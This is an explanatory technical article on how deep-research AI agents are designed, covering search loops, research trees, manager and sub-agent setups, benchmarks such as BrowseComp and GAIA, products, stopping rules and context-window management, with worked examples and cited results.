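# How deep-research agents are built: a single search loop, a research tree, or a manager with search sub-agents

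## What a deep-research agent does and three ways to arrange it

A deep-research agent is a language model that plans an inquiry, searches the web, opens pages, condenses what it reads and writes an answer. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how developers train such agents, defines them by how they repeatedly search, read and reason as new evidence turns up. The agent gives a short answer if the question has one, and otherwise writes a structured report that cites its sources.

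Two questions show how different the work can be. The broad one is to find the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large American companies. It comes from an engineering post by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and Willison (2025) quotes the post at length in *Anthropic*. Each search is easy because the companies publish their directors' names, and no search depends on another. The question is difficult only because it covers several dozen companies.

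The chained question, a case study in *Think Big, Search Small* (Cai, Zhao and Li, 2026), asks for the paternal grandmother of Hugh Montgomerie, 7th Earl of Eglinton. An agent needs only two searches, but it has to run them in order. The first finds Hugh's father, Alexander Montgomerie, and the second uses that name to find Alexander's mother, Margaret Montgomerie. Extra searchers working in parallel would not find the answer any sooner.

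### Tokens, tools and the harness

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take into account at once. Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering*, describe the window as working memory. They contrast it with the knowledge stored in the model's weights during training, which goes out of date and which models recall less reliably than text in the window.

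Web pages quickly fill a model's context window. The web documents in *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) average 32,296 characters. At roughly four characters per token, about 25 of them would fill the 200,000-token limit that Anthropic gave for its research system in June 2025.

A model on its own can only produce text. To search, it writes a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies the input. The harness, which consists of ordinary software and the prompts around the model, does the rest. Yu (2026) describes the routine in *Deep Research of Deep Research*. The harness passes the user's question to the model and checks the output for a tool call. If there is one, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This repeats until a stopping condition ends the run. The model keeps nothing between calls, so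 it can only use what the harness has left in the context.

A research agent mostly uses two tools, one to search the web and one to read pages. In the harness of *SearchSwarm* (2026), a system for long web inquiries, the search tool sends a query to a search engine and returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short extracts. The page-visit tool opens one address and extracts the content. The harness also has a tool for academic literature and one that runs Python code.

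### Think, act, observe

The usual pattern for using these tools comes from *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. The model writes a thought, which is free text about what it has found and what is still missing, and then an action, which is a tool call. The harness returns an observation, which is the tool's result, and the cycle repeats. The model chooses each action *a*ₜ based on the context *c*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ), the full record of observations and actions so far. A thought runs no tool and returns no observation, but it adds text to the context, and the next action depends on that text.

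For the chained question, a useful first thought is that a paternal grandmother is the father's mother, so the agent needs to find the father first. The action is a search for Hugh Montgomerie's father, and the observation gives the name to use in the next search. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) includes a similar trace, in which an agent has to find out who was president of the United States when the iPhone came out. It searches for the release date, gets June 2007, and then looks up the president.

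Yao and colleagues tested the cycle on Google's PaLM-540B model, with a few hand-written examples in the prompt and three actions for using Wikipedia. "Search" returned the first five sentences of a page, "lookup" returned the next sentence containing a given string, and "finish" submitted the answer. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each need two or more Wikipedia passages, the cycle got 27.4% exactly right, compared with 29.4% when the same model reasoned without searching. On Fever, a test of checking claims, the cycle scored 60.9%, compared with 56.3% for reasoning alone.

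The two methods also failed in different ways. In a sample of wrong answers on HotpotQA, invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the failures without search and none of the failures with it. Searches that returned nothing useful caused 23% of the searching agent's failures, and the agent sometimes got stuck repeating the same thought and action.

An older way to connect a model to documents is to retrieve once and answer once. Software fetches the passages that most resemble the user's question and puts them into the context, and the model answers from them. For the chained question, the software would fetch text about Hugh. Unless one of the passages names his grandmother, the model can't answer from them, because nothing in the question would lead the software to a page about Alexander's mother. For the broad question, one retrieval might cover a few of the boards.

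The two methods differ in that an agent can change its next query based on an earlier result. Both can use the same kind of search tool. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues describe agents that query the same sort of passage index several times and refine the query as they go.

### Three arrangements

In the single loop, one agent plans, searches, reads and answers within one running context. The model chooses each search with the raw pages from all earlier searches in its context. This suits the chained question, since the father's name is already in the context when the second search begins. The drawback, which Cai and colleagues describe, is that each retrieved passage stays in the context with the question and the plan, so the context grows with every round. On the broad question, the agent would work through the boards one by one, and pages about the first companies would still take up space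 when it reached the fiftieth.

In a research tree, the model writes the search queries, but code determines whether there is another round of searching. One model call proposes a set of queries, and the harness runs them. Further calls read the results, take notes and propose follow-up queries, which the harness also runs, down to a depth set in advance. Raw pages go only to the model call that handles that branch, and a final call writes the report from the collected notes. A tree with a depth of one would probably stop at Hugh's father.

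In the third arrangement, a manager holds the user's question, divides the work among sub-agents and judges their results. It starts each sub-agent in a fresh context with a brief, which is usually the only information the sub-agent gets about the inquiry. The manager decides what to look into next and leaves the choice of queries and pages to the sub-agent. Only the sub-agent sees the raw pages. It returns a condensed version of its findings, and *SearchSwarm* points out that the manager cannot observe the steps in between. Anthropic's system split the broad question among sub-agents and found the correct answers where a single agent had failed. The chained question went wrong when a weak manager sent a sub-agent to look for the Earl's mother instead of his father.

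These arrangements overlap in practice. A sub-agent runs a single loop, and so does the manager, with an added tool that starts another agent. Rafiei Oskooei and colleagues call the two designs "nested rather than alternative". In SearchSwarm, the manager also has search and page-visit tools, so it can look things up itself. A manager may not need to search at all. Cai and colleagues set aside 256 of their 4,125 test questions because the manager had answered them directly, without starting any sub-agents.

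The manager and its sub-agents can also be the same model. In one of their experiments, Cai and colleagues used one model for both roles, so the manager and sub-agent differed only in their instructions and context. The manager design can also overlap with the research tree. *Hermes* (2026), a system for long reasoning problems, lets sub-agents delegate to further sub-agents down to a fixed depth, where they have to solve the task themselves. It has a depth limit like a tree, but at each level above that limit a model decides what to delegate. When a developer calls a system "multi-agent", it is therefore worth checking which agent chooses the next search and whose context the pages end up in, since the label doesn't specify either.

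### What the benchmarks test

Researchers compare these systems on benchmarks, which are shared sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. The five that matter most for search and research agents test different things.

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), the oldest of these benchmarks, has 466 questions for general assistants, each with one short correct answer. It sorts them into three levels by the number of steps and tools a person needed. At the time, people got 92% right and GPT-4 with plugins got 15%. By October 2025, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) had recorded 64.8% for Claude Opus 4 on the 165 public validation questions.

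BrowseComp consists of 1,266 questions whose answers are short and easy to check but very hard for both people and models to find on the web. Agents use live search, which makes the test realistic, but *CAFE* (2026) notes that the search service changes over time, so nobody can repeat a test under the same conditions.

BrowseComp-Plus removes this problem. Chen and colleagues kept 830 of the BrowseComp questions and replaced the live web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Some contain the evidence, which human annotators checked, and others are plausible distractions. With the documents fixed, researchers can measure the effect of the search tool, which is large. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a traditional keyword search and 70.1% with a newer method that matches by meaning. We may therefore learn little about two agents by comparing them if they used different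 search engines. Researchers still use the benchmark. *CORE* (November 2026), for example, ran all 830 questions on the same collection.

*WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is the closest to the broad question. It sets 200 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, in which an agent has to fill in a table from the live web. One task asks for every Taylor Swift concert from January 2010 to May 2025, and the correct table has 533 rows. *DeepWideSearch* (2025) counts about 451 separate facts in an average WideSearch answer, compared with one in GAIA or BrowseComp.

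The strictest WideSearch score counts a task as solved only if the whole table is right. The best system in 2025 scored 5.1%, and people working alone scored about 20%. Softer scores give credit for correct parts of a table, so they can't be compared with the 5.1%. In July 2026, *SearchOS-V1* (2026) reached 76.9 out of 100 for single entries and 59.7 for complete rows, on a measure that penalises both missing and wrong items.

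*DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests long reports using 100 tasks in 22 fields, collected from experienced practitioners. A language model grades each report against a reference report for coverage, depth, readability and how well it follows the instructions. A separate check tests whether the cited pages support the statements that cite them. Because the tasks have no answer key, scores depend on the judge and the reference report, unlike GAIA scores.

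### The products since 2024

Google released the first product called Deep Research. It launched in Gemini Advanced, the paid version of Google's assistant, on 11 December 2024, as Android Authority reported in *Gemini's latest tool promises to turn hours of research into mere minutes* (2024). According to Google's *Try Deep Research and our new experimental model in Gemini*, the agent drew up a research plan for the user to revise or approve. It then searched in several rounds, each building on the last one's findings, and wrote a report with links to the sources.

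OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with a feature of the same name in ChatGPT. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised that it would do in tens of minutes what would take a person many hours. OpenAI had trained the agent on difficult browsing and reasoning tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The agent learned from this to plan a search in several steps and to backtrack, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Unveils AI Research Tool After DeepSeek Disruption*. OpenAI also warned that the agent might have trouble telling authoritative information from rumours. In April 2025 OpenAI added a cheaper version based on its smaller o4-mini model.

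By the spring of 2025, Du and colleagues could test four such products: Google's, OpenAI's, Perplexity's Deep Research and Grok's Deeper Search. Anthropic published a post describing its manager with parallel sub-agents on 13 June 2025. Willison, who had been sceptical of multi-agent systems, wrote the next day that the post had changed his mind. Later that year, Li and colleagues saw companies and universities moving from single agents to hierarchies. They added that training a whole hierarchy together was not yet practical, so most researchers still trained one planning model with a few tools.

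The products of 2026 gave users more control over the search and also took on other work. Since 10 February 2026, users of OpenAI's agent have been able to connect it to other apps, restrict it to sites they trust and interrupt it to change direction, according to *deep research のご紹介* (2025), the Japanese version of OpenAI's launch post. Small open models also improved. *DR Tulu 2*, by Chen, Faria and colleagues, presents a four-billion-parameter agent from the Allen Institute for AI that trained entirely on simulated search and beat the other open deep-research agents on nine of ten benchmarks. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced Dots, always-on agents that run on its GPT-6 Astra model, according to the International Business Times article *OpenAI Is Entering The Agent Field With 'Dots'* (2026).

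## Building the single search loop

A single search loop needs only a few lines of code. In outline, the harness runs this:

```
context = instructions + tool descriptions + question
calls = 0

repeat:
    output = model(context)
    if output contains no tool call:
        return output                  # the model has chosen to answer

    results = run each tool call in output
    calls = calls + number of tool calls in output

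    if length(context + output + results) > TOKEN_LIMIT:
        return model(context + "Answer now from what you have.")

    context = context + output + results
    if calls >= CALL_LIMIT:
        return model(context + "Answer now from what you have.")
```

The token limit is a little lower than the model's context window, which leaves room for the answer. If the latest results would exceed the limit, the harness omits them. Apart from the model, the developer's main choices are what to put in the instructions, what the tools return and when the run ends.

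Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model that Alibaba's Tongyi Lab released in September 2025 according to Alibaba Cloud, is a useful example because the lab published its prompt, tools and limits. According to the *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025), its basic mode runs the plain ReAct cycle, with up to 128 tool calls and 128,000 tokens of context per question. Its five tools search the web, visit pages, search academic literature, run Python and read uploaded files. In this mode it scored 43.4% on BrowseComp and 70.9% on GAIA. The report lists scores of 51.5% and 67.4% for OpenAI's Deep Research on the same benchmarks.

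### Planning

Tongyi's instructions tell the model to investigate thoroughly, use credible and varied sources, and answer once it has enough information. They don't tell it to make a plan. The model plans in its thoughts between tool calls, so it can change the plan after every result.

Other agents write a plan first. One model call breaks the question into sub-questions, and later calls work through them. This suits the broad question, where the plan is a list of companies and the agent can check which boards are still missing. It helps less with the chained question, because the plan can give the order of the searches but can't contain the second query when the agent hasn't found the father's name yet.

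Early decisions about direction are also the most likely to be wrong. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) sorts failed runs of ReAct-style agents by the stage where they went wrong. On BrowseComp, about 78% of the failed runs went wrong in the exploration stage, often before the agent had a reliable direction. Those agents could change course at any step, so a fixed plan would presumably make a bad start harder to undo.

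Gemini Deep Research starts searching after the user approves its plan, and developers can use the same feature in their own software. Google's documentation for the April 2026 versions, *Gemini Deep Research agent*, describes a setting that makes the agent return a plan instead of starting work. The user can revise the plan over several messages. According to the documentation for Agno, a toolkit for building agents, the agent runs the plan when it receives a request with the setting switched off.

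Reviewing the plan lets the user catch a misread question before the agent spends minutes on it. A user who saw "find the Earl's mother" in the plan for the chained question could correct it at once. But neither the user nor the model has read the pages yet, so Gemini also replans during the run. According to Google, at each step the model has to check everything it has gathered for gaps and contradictions. It also has to weigh a fuller answer against more computation and a longer wait for the user.

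A model that replans at every step can still keep adjusting its plan to fit a wrong guess. Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, ran six open-weight models, including Tongyi's, in the same ReAct loop on BrowseComp-Plus. The answer to one question was the mountain bluebird of Idaho, and one clue was that the place borders a region of a neighbouring country. GLM 5.1 took this to mean a place outside the United States. It settled on Uttarakhand in India, interpreted every other clue to fit, and answered with a Himalayan bird. Kimi K2.6 tested one American state after another against the clues and reached Idaho with almost the same number of searches.

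The sweep failed on a different question. Kimi K2.6 guessed for 90 turns, while GLM 5.1 identified one person in the chain and finished in 19. Across all 830 questions, GLM 5.1 correctly answered 109 that Kimi K2.6 missed, and Kimi K2.6 correctly answered 68 that GLM 5.1 missed.

### Searching

How a model words its queries matters more than how many it runs. Liu and Zhu gave all six models the same search engine, so differences in what they found came from their queries. The model that searched most, gpt-oss-120b, ran a median of 33 searches per question and found 52.0% of the documents that contain the answer. GLM 5.1 searched least, with a median of 14, and found 78.7%. On the 366 questions where only some models found such a document, those models answered correctly 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%.

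Weak queries are common even in agents built for searching. *QREF* (2026) examines 1,992 batches of queries from WebSailor, an open search agent, and finds at least one fault in 47% of them. Vague wording and near-duplicate queries often occurred together. In the chained question, "Alexander Montgomerie mother" would be vague because several members of the family might match the name. Adding "father of the 7th Earl of Eglinton" identifies the right one.

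The developer also sets the number of results per query. Tongyi's search tool returns ten. A longer list is more likely to include the right page, but every extract stays in the context. Liu and Zhu's search tool returned five results with extracts of up to 512 tokens each, for a maximum of 2,560 tokens per search. At that rate, the 30 searches that Tongyi's model typically ran could add about 77,000 tokens. Search results took up 66–85% of the context across the six models, while opened pages took up only 2–16%. A developer short of space should therefore shorten the extracts or remove duplicate results before trying to reduce page visits.

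Tongyi's tool also accepts several queries in one call and runs them at the same time, which saves turns. GLM 5.1 sent 1.87 queries per search turn and needed about 11 such turns per question, compared with 32 for gpt-oss-120b, which sent one query at a time. Batching was associated with slightly better answers even when Liu and Zhu compared models on the same question and controlled for how much evidence each had found. But no query in a batch can use the results of another. An agent could try two wordings of the search for Hugh's father at once, but the search for the grandmother would have to wait for the results.

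### Reading pages

The simplest page tool returns the whole text, so the model can use anything on the page, but one long document can end the run. In a forum post, *PDF urls breaking research task by exceeding context window*, a developer described a request that reached 3,811,560 tokens after a page tool had apparently opened a PDF. The model's limit was 128,000. Cutting pages at a fixed length prevents this, but the agent loses whatever comes after the cut.

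*Lost in the Maze* (Yen, Lee et al., 2025) tested an agent that opened all ten results of every search and put up to 10,000 characters of each page into the context. With OpenAI's o3 model, the agent correctly answered 7% of 300 sampled BrowseComp questions. Most of its runs overflowed the context within ten turns.

A paging tool shows one part of a page at a time. The search agent in HuggingFace's Open Deep Research, an open-source system, for example, has commands to scroll up, scroll down and find a word. Paging works well if the fact the agent needs is near the top of the page or the agent can predict a word that appears next to it. Each scroll takes another tool call, and the agent misses anything it doesn't scroll to.

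Tongyi's visit tool takes an address and a goal from the agent, such as finding the name of the Earl's father. Software turns the page into text, and a second model extracts only the material relevant to the goal. This can shrink a page of several thousand tokens to a few hundred, but the agent can lose facts that the goal didn't mention. If the page also names the grandmother, the extract may omit her, and an agent that later needs her name will have to search for it even though it has already opened the page. The agent also never sees the original text, so it can't check the extract for errors.

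SLIM, Yen and colleagues' agent, does not use the second model. Its page tool opens only the pages the agent picks and returns the section that best matches the agent's query. With GLM-4.7 Flash, an open model, SLIM answered 17.3% of the BrowseComp sample at 4.9 US cents per question. Search-o1, which opens every result and has a model summarise them, answered 7.7% at 15.9 cents. The page tool may not explain the whole difference, since SLIM also uses compaction, which periodically replaces its history with a summary.

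### Stopping

A run normally ends when the model answers instead of calling a tool. This lets easy questions finish after a search or two, but models are poor judges of when they have enough information. *CAVEAT* (2026) tests shopping agents in environments that steer them towards particular products. In all 50 of GPT-5.6 Sol's failed runs on the hardest version, the agent bought an acceptable product from page 1 of 88, while the best product was further down. The agents often said they had searched enough, in both successful and failed runs.

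Agents can also search for too long. A bug report from May 2026, copied by Good First Issue (2026), describes an agent that was asked to summarise the week's sports news. It reasoned that it had enough information but kept searching, and used roughly 200,000 tokens before someone interrupted it. A later run of the same request finished normally.

Developers can add more explicit stopping tests. The tianpan.co blog post *Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes a harness that stops the run when new queries closely resemble old ones. This works for narrow topics but can cut off open-ended research that should move into neighbouring areas. According to the post, a checklist of sub-questions is more reliable. However, the answer will omit any sub-question that isn't on the list.

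Limits on steps, tokens or time ensure that a run ends, but it may end without an answer. LangGraph, a common framework for building agents, raises an error when a run reaches the step limit, according to a reply in the forum thread *How to cap tool and sub-agent calls in DeepAgents?*. Liu and Zhu's harness recorded runs without an answer as incomplete. With Tongyi's model, 38.0% of runs were incomplete, nearly all because the context overflowed. Many of these incomplete runs had already found a document containing the answer.

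Forcing the model to answer can recover some of these runs. When the context goes over its limit in *SearchSwarm*, the harness drops the last round and makes the model answer from the rest. *SearchSwarm* also keeps forced answers in the training data to give the model practice at them. A forced answer may still be a guess, so the instruction to answer should let the model mark what it couldn't confirm.

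Choosing the limit is partly a matter of testing. A chart in OpenAI's launch post shows the pass rate on expert tasks rising with the maximum number of tool calls, and Tongyi's developers found a similar rise on BrowseComp. But most of the benefit comes early. Liu and Zhu estimate that a limit of 20 searches would keep 86–92% of each model's correct answers, and a limit of 40 at least 97%. These figures are optimistic because they assume that a model would give the same answer if the harness stopped it early.

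### The chained question, turn by turn

The table follows an agent with Tongyi's tools through the search for Hugh Montgomerie's paternal grandmother. The token counts are illustrative.

| Turn | Action | Result | Tokens added | Context so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | Instructions, tool descriptions and question | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| 1 | Search for the father of the 7th Earl of Eglinton | Ten titles, addresses and extracts | 900 | 2,100 |
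| 2 | Open a page about Hugh to find his father's name | Extract naming Alexander Montgomerie | 400 | 2,500 |
| 3 | Search for the mother of Alexander, father of the 7th Earl | Ten titles, addresses and extracts | 900 | 3,400 |
| 4 | Open a page about Alexander to find his mother's name | Extract naming Margaret Montgomerie | 400 | 3,800 |
| 5 | Answer | None | 100 | 3,900 |

The agent could skip turn 2 if an extract from the first search already named the father. That would save 400 tokens, but if the agent had the wrong father, it would search for the wrong family in turn 3.

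The choice of page tool makes a much larger difference. If each visit returned a whole page of 8,000 tokens instead of a 300-token extract, the context would end at 19,300 tokens. If every search opened all ten results in full, the second search would take the context past Tongyi's limit of 128,000. The model also processes the whole context again on every call, so even the version with short extracts processes a total of 13,000 tokens over its five calls, and the cost depends on that total.

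### Training the model inside the loop

Tongyi Lab trained the model to choose steps such as looking up the father before the grandmother, or opening a page before answering. A developer could instead write such steps into the code or the prompt, but Tongyi's instructions don't include them.

The lab first trains a general base model to predict the next token in a large body of synthetic text that shows agents planning, reasoning and making decisions. The model then learns to imitate recorded runs by strong open models, after a filter has removed the poor ones. Reinforcement learning follows. The model attempts the same question several times with working tools, and each attempt earns a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The advantage of attempt *i* is its reward minus the average for the group:

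*A*ᵢ = *R*ᵢ − mean(*R*)

If two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. Training makes all the model's outputs in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failed ones less likely, including its thoughts, queries, page choices and decision to stop. Nobody has to label the good decisions, because over many questions they appear more often in successful attempts. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. The developers therefore removed questions that the model always or never got right.

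OpenAI disclosed less about how it trained Deep Research. The February 2025 version ran on an early version of o3 optimised for browsing and data analysis, and each run took 5 to 30 minutes. OpenAI explains in a safety document that the model learned to search, click, scroll, interpret files and use Python through reinforcement learning. Some training tasks had known answers and others had a list of criteria, and another reasoning model graded the results against these.

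In July 2025, OpenAI offered a version of the product with a visual browser as part of ChatGPT agent and kept the original as a separate option. The February 2026 notice lists new user controls but doesn't name the model that now runs the feature.

Three weeks after the launch, Isa Fulford and Josh Tobin, who led the product, explained the approach in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, arguing that optimising directly for the desired outcome works much better than joining models that nobody has trained for the whole task. Tongyi's developers chose the plain loop for a related reason. They cite Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which argues that general methods using more computation eventually beat methods built on human design. On this view, elaborate prompts and rigid structures will go out of date as models improve.

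Both teams were explaining their own products, but some outside evidence supports their view. Yen and colleagues found in their tests that HuggingFace's system, which relies on detailed prompts, used no tools in 10% of its runs. They suspect that complicated workflows can weaken a model's ability to call tools.

The harness still matters after training, because a model adapts to the tools it trained with. Tongyi's model sends its queries as a list, but Liu and Zhu's search tool accepted only a single query, so the harness rejected 11.3% of the model's searches. To keep training stable, Tongyi Lab left out some failed attempts that had passed the length limit without an answer. Training may therefore have done little to teach the model to finish before its context filled up, which would help explain the 38.0% of runs that were incomplete.

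### What failures look like in a log

The log of a run records each thought, tool call and result, and several failures leave a recognisable pattern in it. Repeated queries are the easiest to detect. Liu and Zhu count a query as a repeat if its word overlap with the previous one is at least 85%. Repeats made up 5.0% of the steps from one query to the next for gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate model, and at most 1.5% for the others. Frequent changes of direction are not necessarily a bad sign, since Kimi K2.6 jumped to a new angle in 70% of its steps and had the second-highest accuracy.

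In another pattern, the agent answers right after a search, without opening a page. The six models opened a median of one to three pages per question. Relying on search extracts was less risky in this test than on the live web, because an extract of up to 512 tokens may well contain both the fact and its context. A shorter extract might place Margaret Montgomerie's name next to Alexander's without showing whether she was his mother, wife or daughter.

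An answer that covers more than the log does is a sign that the agent stopped searching too early. If an agent lists the directors of 60 companies but the log contains results for only 20, the other 40 entries came from the model's memory or were made up.

An agent stuck in an endless search keeps running queries that turn up nothing new. In Liu and Zhu's tests, wrong runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones, and most of the extra searches found no new evidence. *DeepStress* (2026) reports that agents based on GPT models generally search more when the documents they get back are worse. An agent looking for something that doesn't exist would probably do the same.

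You can't tell from the log alone whether the fact is missing or the queries are bad. The BrowseComp-Plus collection contains evidence for every question, yet in 48–64% of the wrong runs the model never found a document that contained the answer. After several empty searches, the harness should therefore have the model try a different approach and recheck the earlier results before it accepts "not found". With o3, SLIM declined to answer in 27.7% of its runs on the BrowseComp sample, and in 30.7% the correct answer was in the log but the agent didn't use it.

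## Keeping a long search within the context window

Nearly all of the runs that Tongyi's model left unfinished on BrowseComp-Plus had run out of context, and it is easy to estimate when that will happen. If the instructions and question take up *L*₀ tokens, and each round adds *d* tokens of thought, tool call and result, the length after *t* rounds is:

*L*ₜ = *L*₀ + *d* · *t*

At 3,000 tokens a round, the context passes 128,000 tokens in the 43rd round. The agent finishes the chained question long before that, but the broad question takes 120 rounds if the agent runs one search and opens one page for each of 60 companies. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found that more than 20% of its search tests exceeded its model's 128,000-token window (*DeepSeek-V3.2*, 2025).

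Some models now accept a million tokens, which postpones the overflow, but models use a long context less reliably than a short one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a test in which the model has to find one item among several near-identical ones, such as the fourth poem on a topic in a long conversation. The model scored 91.9 out of 100 on texts of up to 256,000 tokens and 78.3 on those of around a million. On another test, which required tracing links through a large network, its score fell from 61.5 to 41.2.

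### Why accuracy falls before the window is full

The same decline, often called context rot, affects search agents. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, ran four open models in a plain ReAct loop, with windows of roughly 200,000 to 256,000 tokens and a limit of 100 turns. On a sample of 100 BrowseComp questions, no run reached either limit, but Qwen3.5 answered only 35.0% correctly. In 53.4% of its runs, after an average of 22 tool calls, it either gave up or gave a wrong answer that it had described as uncertain in its final reasoning.

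Accuracy dropped sharply as runs grew longer, which could be because agents search longest on the hardest questions. But the agents also gave up or guessed on questions that they answered correctly in at least four out of five attempts. Xia and colleagues had another model mark the steps where an agent was stuck. Among runs of similar length, those with more stuck steps were generally more likely to end with the agent giving up or guessing. The researchers conclude that a record of failed searches in the context makes a model more likely to stop. Telling the agent to keep going hardly helped, and the share of such endings for GLM-4.7 fell only from 58.2% to 57.8%.

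Shortening the context can also make an agent less likely to finish its task. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tested nine mostly older models on synthetic tasks, such as keeping several account balances up to date. If each step succeeds with probability *r*, a task of *H* dependent steps succeeds with probability *r*ᴴ, so an agent that gets 95% of steps right completes 20 steps only 36% of the time. Success usually fell roughly as this formula predicts, and it fell faster when the harness shortened the history. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, rather than the length of the context.

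The two results may conflict less than they seem. An agent tracking balances needs the result of every earlier step, while much of the text in a long web search comes from attempts that led nowhere. A good way to shorten the context has to remove the failed attempts and keep the facts.

### Dropping old results

Developers can shorten the context with a fixed rule or let the model decide more of how to shorten it. The table starts with the simplest rule.

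| Method | What stays | What goes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discard all | The question, and in some versions the last result | All earlier results | Code, at a set length |
| Keep recent rounds | The last few results in full, usually with all thoughts and queries | Older results | Code, in every round |
| Compaction | A summary of the history | Whatever the summary omits | Code decides when, a model decides what |
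| Rebuilt workspace | The question, a running summary, and the last action and result | Everything else | The agent, in every round |
| Context folding | The main thread and a short message from each branch | The steps inside each branch | The agent decides when and what |

Discarding everything works surprisingly well. DeepSeek applied the rule whenever the context passed 80% of the window, and its model's score on BrowseComp rose from 51.4% to 67.6%. A fresh start removes the agent's mistakes along with its findings. For instance, an agent that had settled on Uttarakhand would get another chance to read the clues. *QuarkMedSearch* (2026), which presents a medical search agent, similarly argues that an overflow often means the agent chose a poor plan early on. Discarding everything raised that agent's BrowseComp score from 47.0% to 57.6%. The rule suits the broad question much less well,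 because an agent that had finished 40 boards would lose all that work.

Keeping the recent rounds loses less information. The agent can still see which queries it tried, but a fact from an old page remains only if the agent repeated it in a thought. *LexiHorizon* (2026) also applies this rule during training, and the agent trained this way searched for longer and earned higher rewards. *GLM-5* (2026) combines the two rules by hiding older rounds, then discarding the whole search history if the context still exceeds 32,000 tokens. This combination did better than discarding alone at every computing budget and reached 75.9% on BrowseComp.

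### Compaction at a threshold

Compaction replaces the history with a model-written summary once the context reaches a set length. The summary can keep names and numbers that a discard rule would delete, but the model has to predict which ones the agent will need.

Compaction raised DeepSeek's score to 60.2%, a smaller gain than discarding everything gave, even though the agent took an average of 364 steps. Xia and colleagues found that compaction scored slightly higher on BrowseComp, but they used different models and a much lower threshold, so neither method is clearly better.

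A faulty summary can be worse than a short one. *T1* (2026) describes a training run for agents that work in a computer terminal. The requested summary length did not fit the context budget, so 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary failed, and the harness kept only a short fragment of the history. The agents then repeated finished work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. A developer who saw only the turn count might have mistaken this for more thorough work.

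### Rebuilding the workspace each round

Chen, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *IterResearch*, remove the threshold altogether. In each round, the model writes a thought, an updated running summary *M* and an action *a*. The harness runs the action, gets the result *r*, and builds the next context from scratch:

*s*ₜ₊₁ = (*q*, *M*ₜ₊₁, *a*ₜ, *r*ₜ)

Here *q* is the question. The context stays roughly the same size however long the search runs, because the summary replaces the history.

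Chen and colleagues trained one model to work this way within 40,000 tokens and used the same data to train another to run a plain loop with 64,000. The model with the rebuilt workspace scored 37.3% on BrowseComp, compared with 25.4% for the plain loop. Part of the advantage came from better searching, since the plain loop reached 30.1% with no change to its context when its training data included runs recorded from IterResearch. The method also helped models with no special training, adding 12.7 points for o3 and 19.2 for DeepSeek-V3.1 over a ReAct prompt.

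The fixed size also allows very long runs. On 200 BrowseComp questions, accuracy rose from 5.5% with a limit of 2 turns to 50.1% with a limit of 2,048. The paper's abstract gives these accuracies as 3.5% and 42.5%. At the highest limit, the agent used only about 80 turns on average.

The weakness is that each round's rewrite can drop facts. If each rewrite kept a given detail 99% of the time, the detail would remain after 20 rewrites only about 82% of the time.

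### Branching and folding

Summarising at a fixed length can interrupt the agent in the middle of a task. *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2025) instead lets the agent choose when to condense its context, using two extra tools. "Branch" opens a temporary side thread for one sub-task, and "return" closes it with a short message. The harness then removes, or folds, the steps in between. On the chained question, the agent could open a branch to find Hugh's father and return with "Alexander Montgomerie" and the source, so the main thread would never contain the search results.

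A branch starts with the main thread's context, unlike a sub-agent that gets only a brief, so the agent can see what it has already ruled out.

Sun and colleagues tested a 36-billion-parameter model on 150 BrowseComp-Plus questions. The folding agent had a 32,000-token window and could open up to ten branches, while the plain loop had a single 327,000-token window. Before reinforcement learning, folding scored 42.0% and the plain loop 47.8%. After it, folding scored 62.0% and the plain loop 54.0%.

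The training for folding added penalties for behavior such as filling the main thread with searches or straying from a branch's task. With the same ordinary training as the plain loop, folding scored 56.7%, only four questions ahead of the loop, so most of its advantage came from teaching the model when to branch. After the full training, the main thread averaged under 8,000 tokens, although the agent processed more than 100,000 in total.

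*LongSeeker* (2026) also has the agent manage its own context. On 200 BrowseComp questions, the average length levelled off at about 15,000 tokens.

### The same model with and without context management

Xia and colleagues compared most of these methods on the same models and questions. The table shows their BrowseComp results, and its three middle columns describe Qwen3.5's runs.

| Method | Qwen3.5 correct | Gave up, or unsure and wrong | No answer | Tool calls | GLM-4.7 correct |
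|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 35.0% | 53.4% | 0.0% | 21.7 | 33.8% |
| Discard all | 44.6% | 19.4% | 17.0% | 40.8 | 46.0% |
| Keep last three rounds | 43.8% | 33.8% | 4.2% | 40.5 | 42.0% |
| Compaction at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 2.4% | 38.0% | 57.7 | 49.0% |
| Keep last three, with compaction | 48.2% | 16.2% | 17.6% | 46.8 | 44.6% |
| Context folding | 54.0% | 6.4% | 30.4% | 57.4 | 44.0% |

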